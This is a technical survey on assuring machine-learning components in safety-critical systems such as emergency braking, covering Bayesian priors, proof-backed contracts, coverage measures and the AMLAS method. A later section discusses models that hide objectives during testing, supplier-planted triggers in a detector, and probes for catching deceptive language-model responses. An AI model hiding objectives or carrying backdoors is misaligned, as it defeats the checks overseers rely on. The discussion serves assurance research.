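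Salako and Muhammad recalculated these totals for an assessor who commits only to the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of pfd, with boundaries at one in a million and 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the assessor then needs 46,861 demands with no failures, 52,320 with one or 75,760 with two. If the upper boundary moves to 1 in 4,000, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure, because the assessor's beliefs after the failure are consistent with a pfd of 1 in 4,000, which is slightly too high for the claim.

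Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating in the meantime. However, a neural network is usually repaired by retraining, and the new network may be worse than the old one, so it is no longer cautious to assume that the repair changed nothing.

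### Can a neural network earn such a prior?

The braking camera from the earlier sections missed 8 adults in 2,000 encounters, so the probability that it is fault-free is zero. The same is true of any detector with a known failure inside its ODD. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) intended the probability of perfection for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", which excludes a network that interprets street scenes.

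A weaker prior might be achievable, such as 95 percent confidence that the pfd is at most a small number ε. Strigini and Povyakalo show that CBI still works in this case, but the benefit disappears unless ε is very small compared with 1/m. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the camera has passed 1,000 encounters, the guaranteed minimum chance of surviving 10,000 more is 35 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for ε = 0. A camera with a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail once on average in those 10,000 encounters.

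In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) make the most direct attempt to justify a prior for a neural network. They divide the network's error into three parts. The Bayes error is the part that no classifier could avoid, for instance because people disagree about the right label. The approximation error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best network with the chosen architecture. The estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one that training produced. They argue that good engineering aims to reduce the last two to zero, much as good conventional engineering aims for software without faults. They acknowledge that nobody has established a quantitative link between most development activities and these errors.

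The worked example obtains a prior from local robustness proofs. If every possible input is pictured as a point on a line, each proof covers a short interval around a correctly labelled example. If these intervals cover 90 percent of the line and all inputs are equally likely, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 10 percent. The assessor then decides how confident to be in this bound, based on how much they trust the verifier and the assumption that every input near an example deserves the same label.

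This is far harder for images. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, a proof for changes of one brightness step covers about 1 in 10^5932 of all possible images. Most possible images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can say exactly which ones to exclude. Zhao and colleagues also describe the confidence attached to the bound as an open problem and give no figure for a real network.

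Bloomfield and Rushby reject the approach for AI in general because they think learned components cannot currently be understood well enough. A small network with physical inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, is a better candidate because a verifier can check a property over its entire input range. Even then, the prior would apply only to the properties checked, and verifying those properties did not prevent near-collisions in simulated flight. For a pedestrian detector, no published argument comes close to supporting t = 95 percent.

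### Dividing the claim with contracts

Engineers who cannot justify a prior for the network can still use what they know about the parts around it. One method is to give each part an assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption A about the part's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee G about its behaviour. The part satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. For example, a distance sensor's contract might assume dry weather and guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres. In heavy rain the sensor satisfies this contract whatever it reports, so a contract with a very narrow assumption is easy to satisfy but of little use.

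Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, which they have since revised, describe a tool that combines such contracts into an assurance case. Engineers describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, which thus serves as the operational profile. They can support each contract in one of three ways:

- They can run simulations on random scenes and calculate a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds.
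- They can write a proof that Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, accepts. The contract then holds with probability 1.
- They can assume the contract, for example because a supplier guarantees it, and the tool records the assumption in the case.

The tool then works upwards from the parts to the whole system. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is true even if the parts tend to fail at the same time, because the rule adds their chances of failure.

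Vin and colleagues add a new rule, the weak merge, for two contracts on the same part under different conditions. Suppose the first contract covers conditions A₁, which occur with probability a, and the second covers everything else. If they hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂ in their own conditions, the merged contract holds with probability at least

a × p₁ + (1 − a) × p₂.

If engineers can prove the first contract, p₁ is 1 and they only have to test the rest. In practice, the tool draws random scenes and counts any scene the proof covers as a success without simulating it.

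Contracts also help when a part changes. After retraining a camera network, engineers must repeat every test that involved it, but a proof about the brake controller still holds.

### Emergency braking and a drone

In the first case study, a car must keep its distance from the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a filter takes the median of the three. If the distance is too short, a safety filter commands full braking. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the safety filter always issues this command. They also proved that the median is accurate whenever the radar and laser both are.

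The rest of the argument depends on four assumptions about the car's sensors and brakes. The radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. The speedometer is always right, and full braking slows the car by the expected amount with probability at least 99 percent. The radar and laser conditions both hold in 35 percent of scenes, so the team could spend all its simulation time on the other 65 percent.

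In the second study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay at least a metre from both the wall and the floor, and keep approaching either surface while it is far away. It estimates its position by satellite navigation and by visual-inertial odometry, which tracks movement with a camera and motion sensors. The team assumed that both methods are accurate to within 0.3 metres under their rated conditions and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. They proved the contracts for the controllers and the filter, and the proof covers 53 percent of scenes.

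| After eight hours of simulation | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Scenes sampled for simulation outside the proof | 4,177 | 1,738 |
| Contract violations in those simulations | 197 | 0 |
| Lower bound on success, using the proof | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound from the whole-system comparison | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence in both bounds | 99.8% | 99.9% |

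With the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a better bound for the car than eight hours without it. The whole-system label is slightly misleading here, because the comparison used the same safety filter proof and assumptions about the speedometer and brakes. It differed only in testing the distance estimate under all conditions.

None of these simulations included a real neural network. Vin and colleagues replaced each sensor with a formula that adds an error to the true distance or position. The car's simulated camera never receives an image, and its errors follow a bell curve. The study therefore demonstrates how to combine proofs, prior confidence and tests, but provides no evidence about learned perception. The bounds apply to the simulated world, and the team leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

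The published counts also cast doubt on one of the assumptions. The distance estimate violated its contract in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1 percent) when the team tested the car under all conditions, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4 percent) when they tested it only in conditions the proof doesn't cover. If the estimate never failed in the 35 percent of scenes that the proof covers, the test under all conditions should have produced about 128 violations. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The simulated radar or laser may sometimes have broken its guarantee in good conditions. If so, the higher bound isn't valid even in the simulation. Engineers could check this by simulating only a few hundred of the scenes that the proof lets them skip.

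In the drone study, the gain comes entirely from the scenes that the team did not need to simulate. Neither run produced a failure, and the zero-failure formula reproduces both bounds. The run without the proof had 1,752 successes. The run with the proof had 1,738, plus 1,980 scenes that the proof covered, so its bound on the failure probability was about half as large. If a proof covers a fraction a of the scenes, it multiplies the bound by about 1 − a. To lower the bound to one failure in a million with the same number of simulations, the proof would have to cover 99.975 percent of all scenes. That is plausible for a component whose difficult conditions are rare and easy to describe, but few perception networks are like that.

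### Proofs that an AI wrote

The Lean proofs for the car took a long time to write by hand. Vin and colleagues consider the drone similarly complex, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote its proofs in a few minutes. People can use these proofs in a safety case without trusting the AI, because Lean checks every step and rejects invalid proofs. The neural network verifiers in VNN-COMP usually offer no such check, so their users have to trust the verifier itself.

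The AI also could not make the task easier by proving a weaker statement, because ScenicProver generates each theorem directly from the contract and the component's code, and the AI supplies only the proof. Engineers still have to trust the translation into theorems, which currently handles only simple code without loops. They also have to check that the contracts express what they intended. For example, the car's top-level contract assumes that the car starts at rest and at a safe distance, so it does not cover a car that is already moving when a slower vehicle cuts in ahead of it.

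Proofs that take little effort make it practical to divide a system into many more contracts and to prove them again after each change, but the assumptions are no more reliable than before. If an engineer is only 90 percent sure that the radar and laser meet their guarantees, confidence in the 94.59 percent bound can fall from 99.8 to about 90 percent, regardless of how many theorems Lean has checked.

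## Testing with partial knowledge of a network's inputs and internals

Engineers who test a real network usually know more about it than its outputs. They know that some kinds of image are common and others rare, and that two almost identical images should get the same label. They may also be able to record the network's intermediate values.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use knowledge of the inputs to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small regions called cells. For each cell they estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in it, and λᵢ, the fraction of its inputs that the network misclassifies. The overall probability of misclassification is then

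λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells.

For a component that only classifies, this is the pfd. Suppose the braking camera's encounters fall into three cells, with these invented figures.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Misclassified within the cell | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Night, street lighting | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Night, heavy rain | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
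| All encounters | 100% | | 0.38% |

The rarest cell contributes more than half of the total, so a small error in its share of encounters greatly changes the total. If heavy rain accounts for 2 percent of encounters and daylight for 89 percent, the total rises to 0.58 percent.

Knowing the shares also makes each test more informative. A random sample would put only 1 percent of the tests in heavy rain. If engineers instead run about 10 percent of the tests in heavy rain and 22 percent under street lighting, then weight the results by the true shares, they can estimate the total just as precisely with less than half as many tests.

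### Labels for images that nobody has labelled

To measure λᵢ, engineers need the correct label for every input they try in the cell. Dong and colleagues define astuteness as the probability that the network gives the correct label to an input drawn from a region, so λᵢ is 1 minus the cell's astuteness. Unlike robustness, astuteness requires the correct label, so a network that labels every image "dog" is astute only around pictures of dogs.

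The labels come from a property called r-separation. A set of images has this property if any two with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, measured by the largest difference in any one pixel value. All the images in a cell with a radius smaller than r must therefore share a label. Dong and colleagues cite a study of several image datasets in which r was three to seven times the radii that researchers commonly use for robustness. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, they could use a radius of about 25 brightness steps out of 255. An engineer can then make thousands of noisy copies of one labelled photograph and score the network on them without anyone labelling the copies.

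Engineers have to estimate r from the closest pair of differently labelled images in their data, and that distance can only shrink as they collect more images. For the braking car, a photograph of a person in dark clothes beside an unlit wall may differ from one of the wall alone by only a few brightness steps. The safe radius would then be tiny in the kind of encounter where the camera most needs testing.

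When a cell contains no labelled image, Dong and colleagues run the network on random inputs from the cell and take its most frequent answer as the correct label. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, this procedure records no errors. They acknowledge that such regions would need another detection method or human labelling. When a cell contains images with different labels, they cautiously assume that the network misclassifies everything in it.

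They first tried the model on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. Using 62,500 cells, they estimated a misclassification rate of 0.49 percent. This was higher than the 0.30 percent they got by weighting all cells equally, because many of the points lay near the boundary between the classes, where the network made most of its mistakes. But the network misclassified 1.8 percent of the test points. If those points were a random sample of the inputs the network would meet in use, the test error is also an estimate of λ, so unless the sample was very small, the cell-based estimates missed some errors.

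### Why the frequency of an image is hard to estimate

Dong and colleagues use kernel density estimation to estimate how often each cell occurs. This method places a small hump of probability on each recorded input and averages the humps. It works reasonably well for points on a square, but a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if the range of each number were split only into dark and bright halves, there would be more than 10^924 cells. The dataset has 60,000 images, so almost every cell would be empty.

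They therefore compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from that list. They estimate densities over these lists, which have 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. They then measure astuteness around a sample of the original images and weight the results by the estimated densities.

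The table compares the resulting estimates with ordinary test errors. In adversarial training, developers train the network on images altered to provoke mistakes.

| Network | Error on test images | Estimated misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
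| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks differently. The estimates assume that every image within a cell is equally likely, so they include many images with random pixel noise that a good camera would rarely produce. On clean images, the network with ordinary training makes about half as many mistakes.

In the digit example, the estimate depends heavily on the densities. With equal weights, the estimate for the first network was higher than its test error of 2.35 percent. The density weights alone reduced it to 0.047 percent, a reduction of at least about fifty times. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile, but their weighting also seems to count frequency twice. If the images are a random sample of use, common kinds already appear more often among them. In the three-cell example, 1,000 random encounters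 would include 900 in daylight, 90 under street lighting and 10 in heavy rain. Weighting each encounter again by its cell's share would give a misclassification rate of 0.11 percent instead of 0.38 percent.

After compression, the reconstructed images keep the main object but blur the background, so the density describes only what the autoencoder retains. For a pedestrian detector, the blurred background might include a faint figure at the edge of the road.

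Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two robots. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification rate in the simulated mission of an underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, such as pipes and oil barrels. It did not reliably help a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, and it reduced that robot's average precision, a combined score for missed objects and false detections, from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. They conclude that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. A more direct check of the model used a medical decision tool with only 11 inputs. The model's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples, but nobody has made a comparable check for a camera on the road.

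### Neuron coverage and surprise

Engineers who can inspect a network's internals might hope to use them to judge whether their tests are thorough. For conventional software, programmers use code coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. The 2017 paper on the testing tool DeepXplore adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

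Later measures record neuron outputs in more detail. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training images, and three tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 counts the neuron as covered after the first test. K-multisection coverage divides the training range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach, which is two if k = 5. Neuron boundary coverage measures whether tests produce outputs outside the training range, such as the 12, while strong neuron activation coverage includes only outputs above the range. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

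Surprise adequacy scores a new input by comparing its whole pattern of activations with the patterns that the training images produced. One version estimates how likely the new pattern is, and another measures its distance from the training patterns. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into intervals and measures the share of intervals that contain at least one test input's score. The same scores can flag unfamiliar inputs while a system is running.

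Testers also use these measures to generate new images. They alter an image, keep the altered version if it increases coverage, and repeat. DeepXplore searches for images that activate new neurons and on which several networks with the same task disagree. The disagreement serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the images. However, this method misses errors that all the networks share.

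The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak. A statement that never runs has no effect on a program's output, whereas a neuron below the coverage threshold can still affect the network's output. A few images are also often enough to achieve high neuron coverage.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019; a different team from the one behind the reliability model) compared the robustness of 100 networks with the coverage that the standard test images achieved on each. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with an estimate of how much an image must change before the network labels it differently. Retraining on images that increased coverage did not reliably improve robustness. But the study compared different networks on the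 same test images, so it does not show whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults in a given network.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images to test whether coverage and surprise measures correlate with the number of faults a test set exposes. They drew 60 random test sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted the faults each set exposed. Because many similar mistakes may have one cause, they grouped misclassified images by similarity and counted each group as one fault. No measure correlated consistently with the number of faults. On one network for handwritten digits, the correlation for neuron boundary coverage was −0.30 in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200. Some such results would be expected by chance in this many comparisons.

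Geometric diversity did better without using the tested network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate, pretrained network to turn each image into a vector of features, then calculated the volume that the vectors span. Similar images have nearly parallel vectors, which span little volume. The correlation with faults was consistent but weak, between 0.25 and 0.39, which accounts for at most 15 percent of the variation in the test sets' ranking. Diversity can help engineers choose which images to label, but a diverse test set is poor evidence that the network is safe.

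Earlier studies reported better results for coverage because most used adversarial images, which tend to both raise coverage and cause errors. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, mention a more favourable result for natural test generation, a strong correlation between input distribution coverage and fault detection. Input distribution coverage does not depend on the network's internals. Like geometric diversity, it measures the variety of the inputs, using an autoencoder to describe each image and counting the combinations of features that the tests include.

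### The dispute over Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blamed the poor record of coverage on the habit of treating neurons separately and sorting their continuous outputs into a few categories. They proposed a measure called Neural Coverage (NLC), which describes how widely the activations of a whole layer vary. For a layer with m neurons,

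NLC = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of their outputs, a measure of how the two vary together. Each neuron also pairs with itself, which contributes its variance. The score for a network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC tracked the diversity of test sets and their ability to reveal errors across nine networks.

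Kim and colleagues object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure, including monotonicity, which means that adding a test never lowers the score. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests.

Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by updating the score only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Testing +10 and −10 before +5 and −5 leaves the score at 100, while the reverse order raises it from 25 to only 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, NLC varied by up to 4.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 10.4 percent on ImageNet. The last layer supplied more than 89 percent of the total, so the rest of the network had little effect on NLC. NLC also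 has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to tell when they have done enough.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues evaluated the measure. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance which test sets deserved higher scores, for example ranking ordinary test images above images with small adversarial changes that did not alter the network's answers. Kim and colleagues checked this ranking on 101 networks in which they had deliberately planted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faulty networks and the altered images exposed 46. This small difference shows that the assumed ranking is not always right.

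In an assurance case, high neuron coverage is almost no evidence of safety, because an unsafe network is about as likely to achieve it as a safe one. Low coverage can still help engineers decide what to test next. For example, if night-time recordings leave a large group of neurons inactive, engineers can look for the kinds of scene that activate them.

### Searching for failures of the whole system

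A wrong label matters for safety only if it makes the car do something dangerous. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Veith, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) describes a gray-box search by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia that uses this fact. The three researchers state the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on values over time, such as "the distance to the pedestrian never reaches zero". They then replace the learned classifier in their model of the system with an imaginary one that is always right.

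Dreossi and colleagues first analyse the system as if its classifier were perfect. This separates the situations where the system meets its requirement from those where it fails for another reason, such as weak brakes. They then look for classifier errors only in the first group, where an error could turn a safe outcome into an accident. They speed up the search by using a simpler approximation of the classifier.

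The braking car example shows how this narrows the search. At 40 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 14.4 metres to stop, including the half-second delay. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, even a perfect detector can't prevent the collision, so testing the network in that situation reveals nothing about the cause. At 20 metres, the car has 5.6 metres to spare. The detector can miss the person for half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and the car will still stop in time. At 15 metres, the detector can miss the person in only one frame. Engineers should therefore look for long runs of missed frames at 20 metres and much shorter ones at 15.

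The engineers must then run each suspicious scene through the real network and the full simulation, because the approximation may produce false errors or miss real ones. The search is a form of debug testing, so it does not measure how often the car will fail this way on the road.

### Probes, and what an internal measurement has to show

Interpretability researchers study what a network's internal values represent. One of their tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Suppose the braking network misses 40 of 50 dummies in reflective jackets, but a probe on one of its middle layers detects 49 of them. The later layers are losing information that the middle layer contains, so the engineers might concentrate on retraining those later layers. If the probe also fails, they may need better training images or a better camera.

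A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Engineers can test whether it does with activation patching, in which they copy activations from a run on one image into a run on another and check whether the output changes. If activations from an image with a pedestrian make the network detect a pedestrian in an image of an empty road, those activations help cause the detection.

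Even a causal finding does not show how often the camera will fail. If engineers want to use a surprise score to argue that the camera is reliable in ordinary traffic, the same tests must give the same score in any order. The engineers must also show that failures become more common as the score rises, using natural images that they did not use to develop it. They must check this again after retraining, which changes the activations. Finally, they must turn the score into a claim about the failure rate, because "low surprise" cannot be compared with a target of 1 in 1,000.

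One way to do so is to use the score to define cells. Suppose 2 percent of encounters have a high score, and the camera misses 5 percent of the pedestrians in those encounters and 0.05 percent in the rest. Its overall miss rate is then about 0.15 percent. The engineers can run extra tests on the high-scoring encounters and use the weights to correct for the oversampling. Because they measure the miss rate in each group directly, the estimate remains valid even if the score is a poor guide to failure, though a poor score saves them fewer tests. Dong and colleagues mention two similar published methods, by Li and colleagues and by Guerriero and colleagues. Both use extra information about likely errors to choose test images for estimating a network's accuracy in use.

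### Claims that tests of behaviour cannot support

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some safety claims need evidence from a model's internals. They focus on the most capable AI models, whose regulation increasingly calls for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model without one, so the results are not evidence that the objective is absent.

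They accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many other claims, such as a limit on errors under specified conditions. Most claims about a pedestrian detector are like this. An exception is the claim that a supplier has not planted a trigger, such as a particular sticker that makes the network ignore whoever wears it. If the sticker appears in none of 4,603 random encounters, a sabotaged network can pass the test as easily as one without the trigger.

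Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of a language model's deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest ones. The probes' practical value depends on how common deception is. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, they will flag about 100 honest responses for each deceptive one they catch.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme in which an independent verifier repeats three kinds of analysis on a model to test a specific claim, such as that it refuses to help with biological weapons. A probe must detect the relevant requests, activation patching must identify components that the refusals depend on, and a comparison must show that the mechanism appeared during safety training. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance, and the verifier publishes the outcome even if the analysis fails. As of May 2026, they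 considered probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in secure computing environments for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not full patching for models with more than 400 billion.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence could create the same false confidence as behavioural tests. A probe can give reproducible results without measuring whatever produces the safe behaviour, and developers could train a model to pass. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but not impossible. The braking network is small enough for all three, but engineers who don't know what a planted trigger looks like have no examples for training a probe to detect it. If the pilot cannot produce reproducible evidence, Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to ask developers to prove narrower claims.

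## The argument for a machine learning component, stage by stage

Coverage scores, probes and reliability estimates can each support one claim about a network. A safety case must also cover where the component's requirements came from, why the training data suit them, and why the component will behave in the car as it did in the laboratory. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, addresses these questions in six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method for engineers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises it slightly and adds a worked example.

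Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the engineers to fill in. AMLAS is mainly for networks that developers train on labelled examples before deployment.

| Stage | What goes in | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its environment | The allocated requirements, and a declared assumption that they are the right ones |
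| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | Expert reviews or simulations of the translation |
| 3. Data management | The requirements on the model | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of their creation, validation results |
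| 4. Model learning | The requirements, development data and internal test data | The model passes the internal tests, and the developers built it in an appropriate way | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The finished model, its requirements and the verification data | The model meets its requirements on inputs that played no part in development | Independent test results, and proofs where feasible |
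| 6. Deployment | The model, and descriptions of the system and its environment | The allocated requirements still hold once the model runs in the system | A log of assumptions, hardware checks, integration tests, monitoring |

Engineers usually go through the stages more than once. If the model fails its verification tests in fog, for example, they may have to collect more foggy images and train it again.

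### From a hazard to a number

At the scoping stage, a requirement does not refer to any machine learning technique or metric. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. Quantifying such a requirement takes several steps.

Paterson and colleagues show the steps for a car that has to recognise stop signs. If it misses one, it may enter a junction at speed. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. Suppose they allow one, and the car passes 200 stop signs in that distance. It must then miss no more than 0.5 percent of signs.

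The camera records many frames of each sign. Suppose it records 30 frames a second and the car approaches at 50 km/h. With a half-second delay and comfortable braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 39 metres to stop. If the detector works from 80 metres, the car covers 41 metres before it has to brake, and the camera records about 88 frames in that distance. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. With the invented figures above, that means about 84 detections per sign, which should be plenty.

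This reasoning assumes that the missed frames are spread evenly over the signs. A detector that finds 19 out of every 20 signs in all their frames and never finds the twentieth also averages 95 percent, but the car would then drive through 5 percent of its stop signs, ten times the allowance. The engineers therefore also need a limit on long runs of missed frames.

False detections are hazardous too, and Paterson and colleagues allow them in fewer than 1 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, that could still mean a false stop sign every three or four seconds, so the braking software has to wait for several detections. A third requirement is for the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

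Scoping mistakes carry over into every later stage, because the rest of the argument assumes the allocated requirements are right. For example, Hawkins and colleagues let engineers demand less of a network if a human can take over, but people who supervise a reliable machine tend to trust it too much. Engineers may also overlook a hazard. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose hazard analysis had to be reopened after deployment. One new hazard was that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

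### Requirements on the model

A detector draws boxes on an image, so the second stage translates requirements expressed in metres and missed signs into measures that engineers can calculate from boxes. Intersection over union (IoU), for example, is the area where the predicted box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and the placement of boxes into a single score between 0 and 1. Paterson and colleagues require a score of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

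The typical mistake is to choose a measure that doesn't match the hazard. Two detectors can have the same score even though one misses more signs and the other reports more false ones. The engineers must show that any detector scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements, and it is hard to see how an average could guarantee that. Separate limits on missed signs, false signs and position would be easier to justify.

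### Arguing that the data are good enough

AMLAS requires four properties of the data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

Data are relevant if they represent what the component will meet in use. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in the UK but the images come from Germany. The engineers remove images of signs that British roads don't have, and argue that the camera that took the pictures is comparable to the car's. This argument has gaps, because removing German signs does not add missing British ones, and German traffic drives on the other side of the road.

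Accuracy concerns measurement and labelling. Each box has to contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. As evidence, the engineers record how they trained the annotators and check a random sample of the boxes.

Balance means that the data contain enough examples of each class. The engineers in the example want equal numbers of every road sign but have too few signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife. They merge these signs into one class and discard some of the many speed-limit signs. This balances the data, but the network can no longer distinguish one animal warning from another, which is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

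Completeness means the data cover the conditions named in the requirements. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations for every kind of sign, although some cannot occur. The engineers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They then need to show that the network responds to synthetic rain much as it does to real rain.

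The data go into three sets. Developers train the model on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. An independent team keeps the verification data until the developers consider the model ready for release. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect the verification data with an "adversarial mindset", so the set contains a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases. It does not have to be balanced or complete.

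### Training, verification and deployment

During model learning, the developers record each decision and its reason in a log. For example, they might start from the weights of a network that has already worked in an autonomous truck, because the two vehicles see similar scenes. The main risk is in selecting the final model, because the best internal test score among many candidates is probably too optimistic. Selection can also involve a safety decision, because one acceptable candidate may miss fewer signs while another reports fewer false ones.

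Verification combines tests with proofs where possible. In the stop-sign example, the engineers use the DeepCert tool to add simulated fog to the verification images and find how much the model can tolerate. In an illustrative result, the model meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. This is useful only if the engineers can show that 0.5 is thicker than any fog in the ODD. Verification also fails if data leak between the development and verification sets, for instance when neighbouring frames of the same sign appear in both.

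Deployment can change the model. The computer in the car may need a version that stores the weights with less precision, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that hardware. They also log their assumptions about sensors, software libraries and likely inputs, and plan how to detect when one stops being true, though these checks won't cover assumptions that nobody wrote down.

### SMIRK, a complete public case

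In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a commercial driving simulator. They believe this was the first complete use of the method by people who had not helped develop it. They published the code, 185 gigabytes of data and all 34 documents that AMLAS then required.

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would reach one within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters searches the camera image for a pedestrian. When it finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, runs an out-of-distribution check, which tests whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The autoencoder reconstructs the image, and a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests something unfamiliar. If the image passes this check and satisfies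 a few simple rules, the car brakes at full power.

The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the driver cannot prevent. The team turned these hazards into numerical requirements but did not derive all the numbers from an acceptable accident rate. For example, it took the 93 percent detection rate from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance, then checked by experiment that the rate was suitable for SMIRK.

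The images show eight simulated people, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and five geometric shapes that should not trigger braking. The mix of men, women and children roughly follows Swedish statistics on pedestrian deaths, with more women added for fairness. However, each person appears in only one of the three datasets. The detector therefore trained on three adults in casual or business clothes, and was first tested on a child and a construction worker during verification. This makes the verification stricter, but the training data lack the variety of the full dataset.

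Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model led the verification, which used 208,884 images. The table gives the main results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
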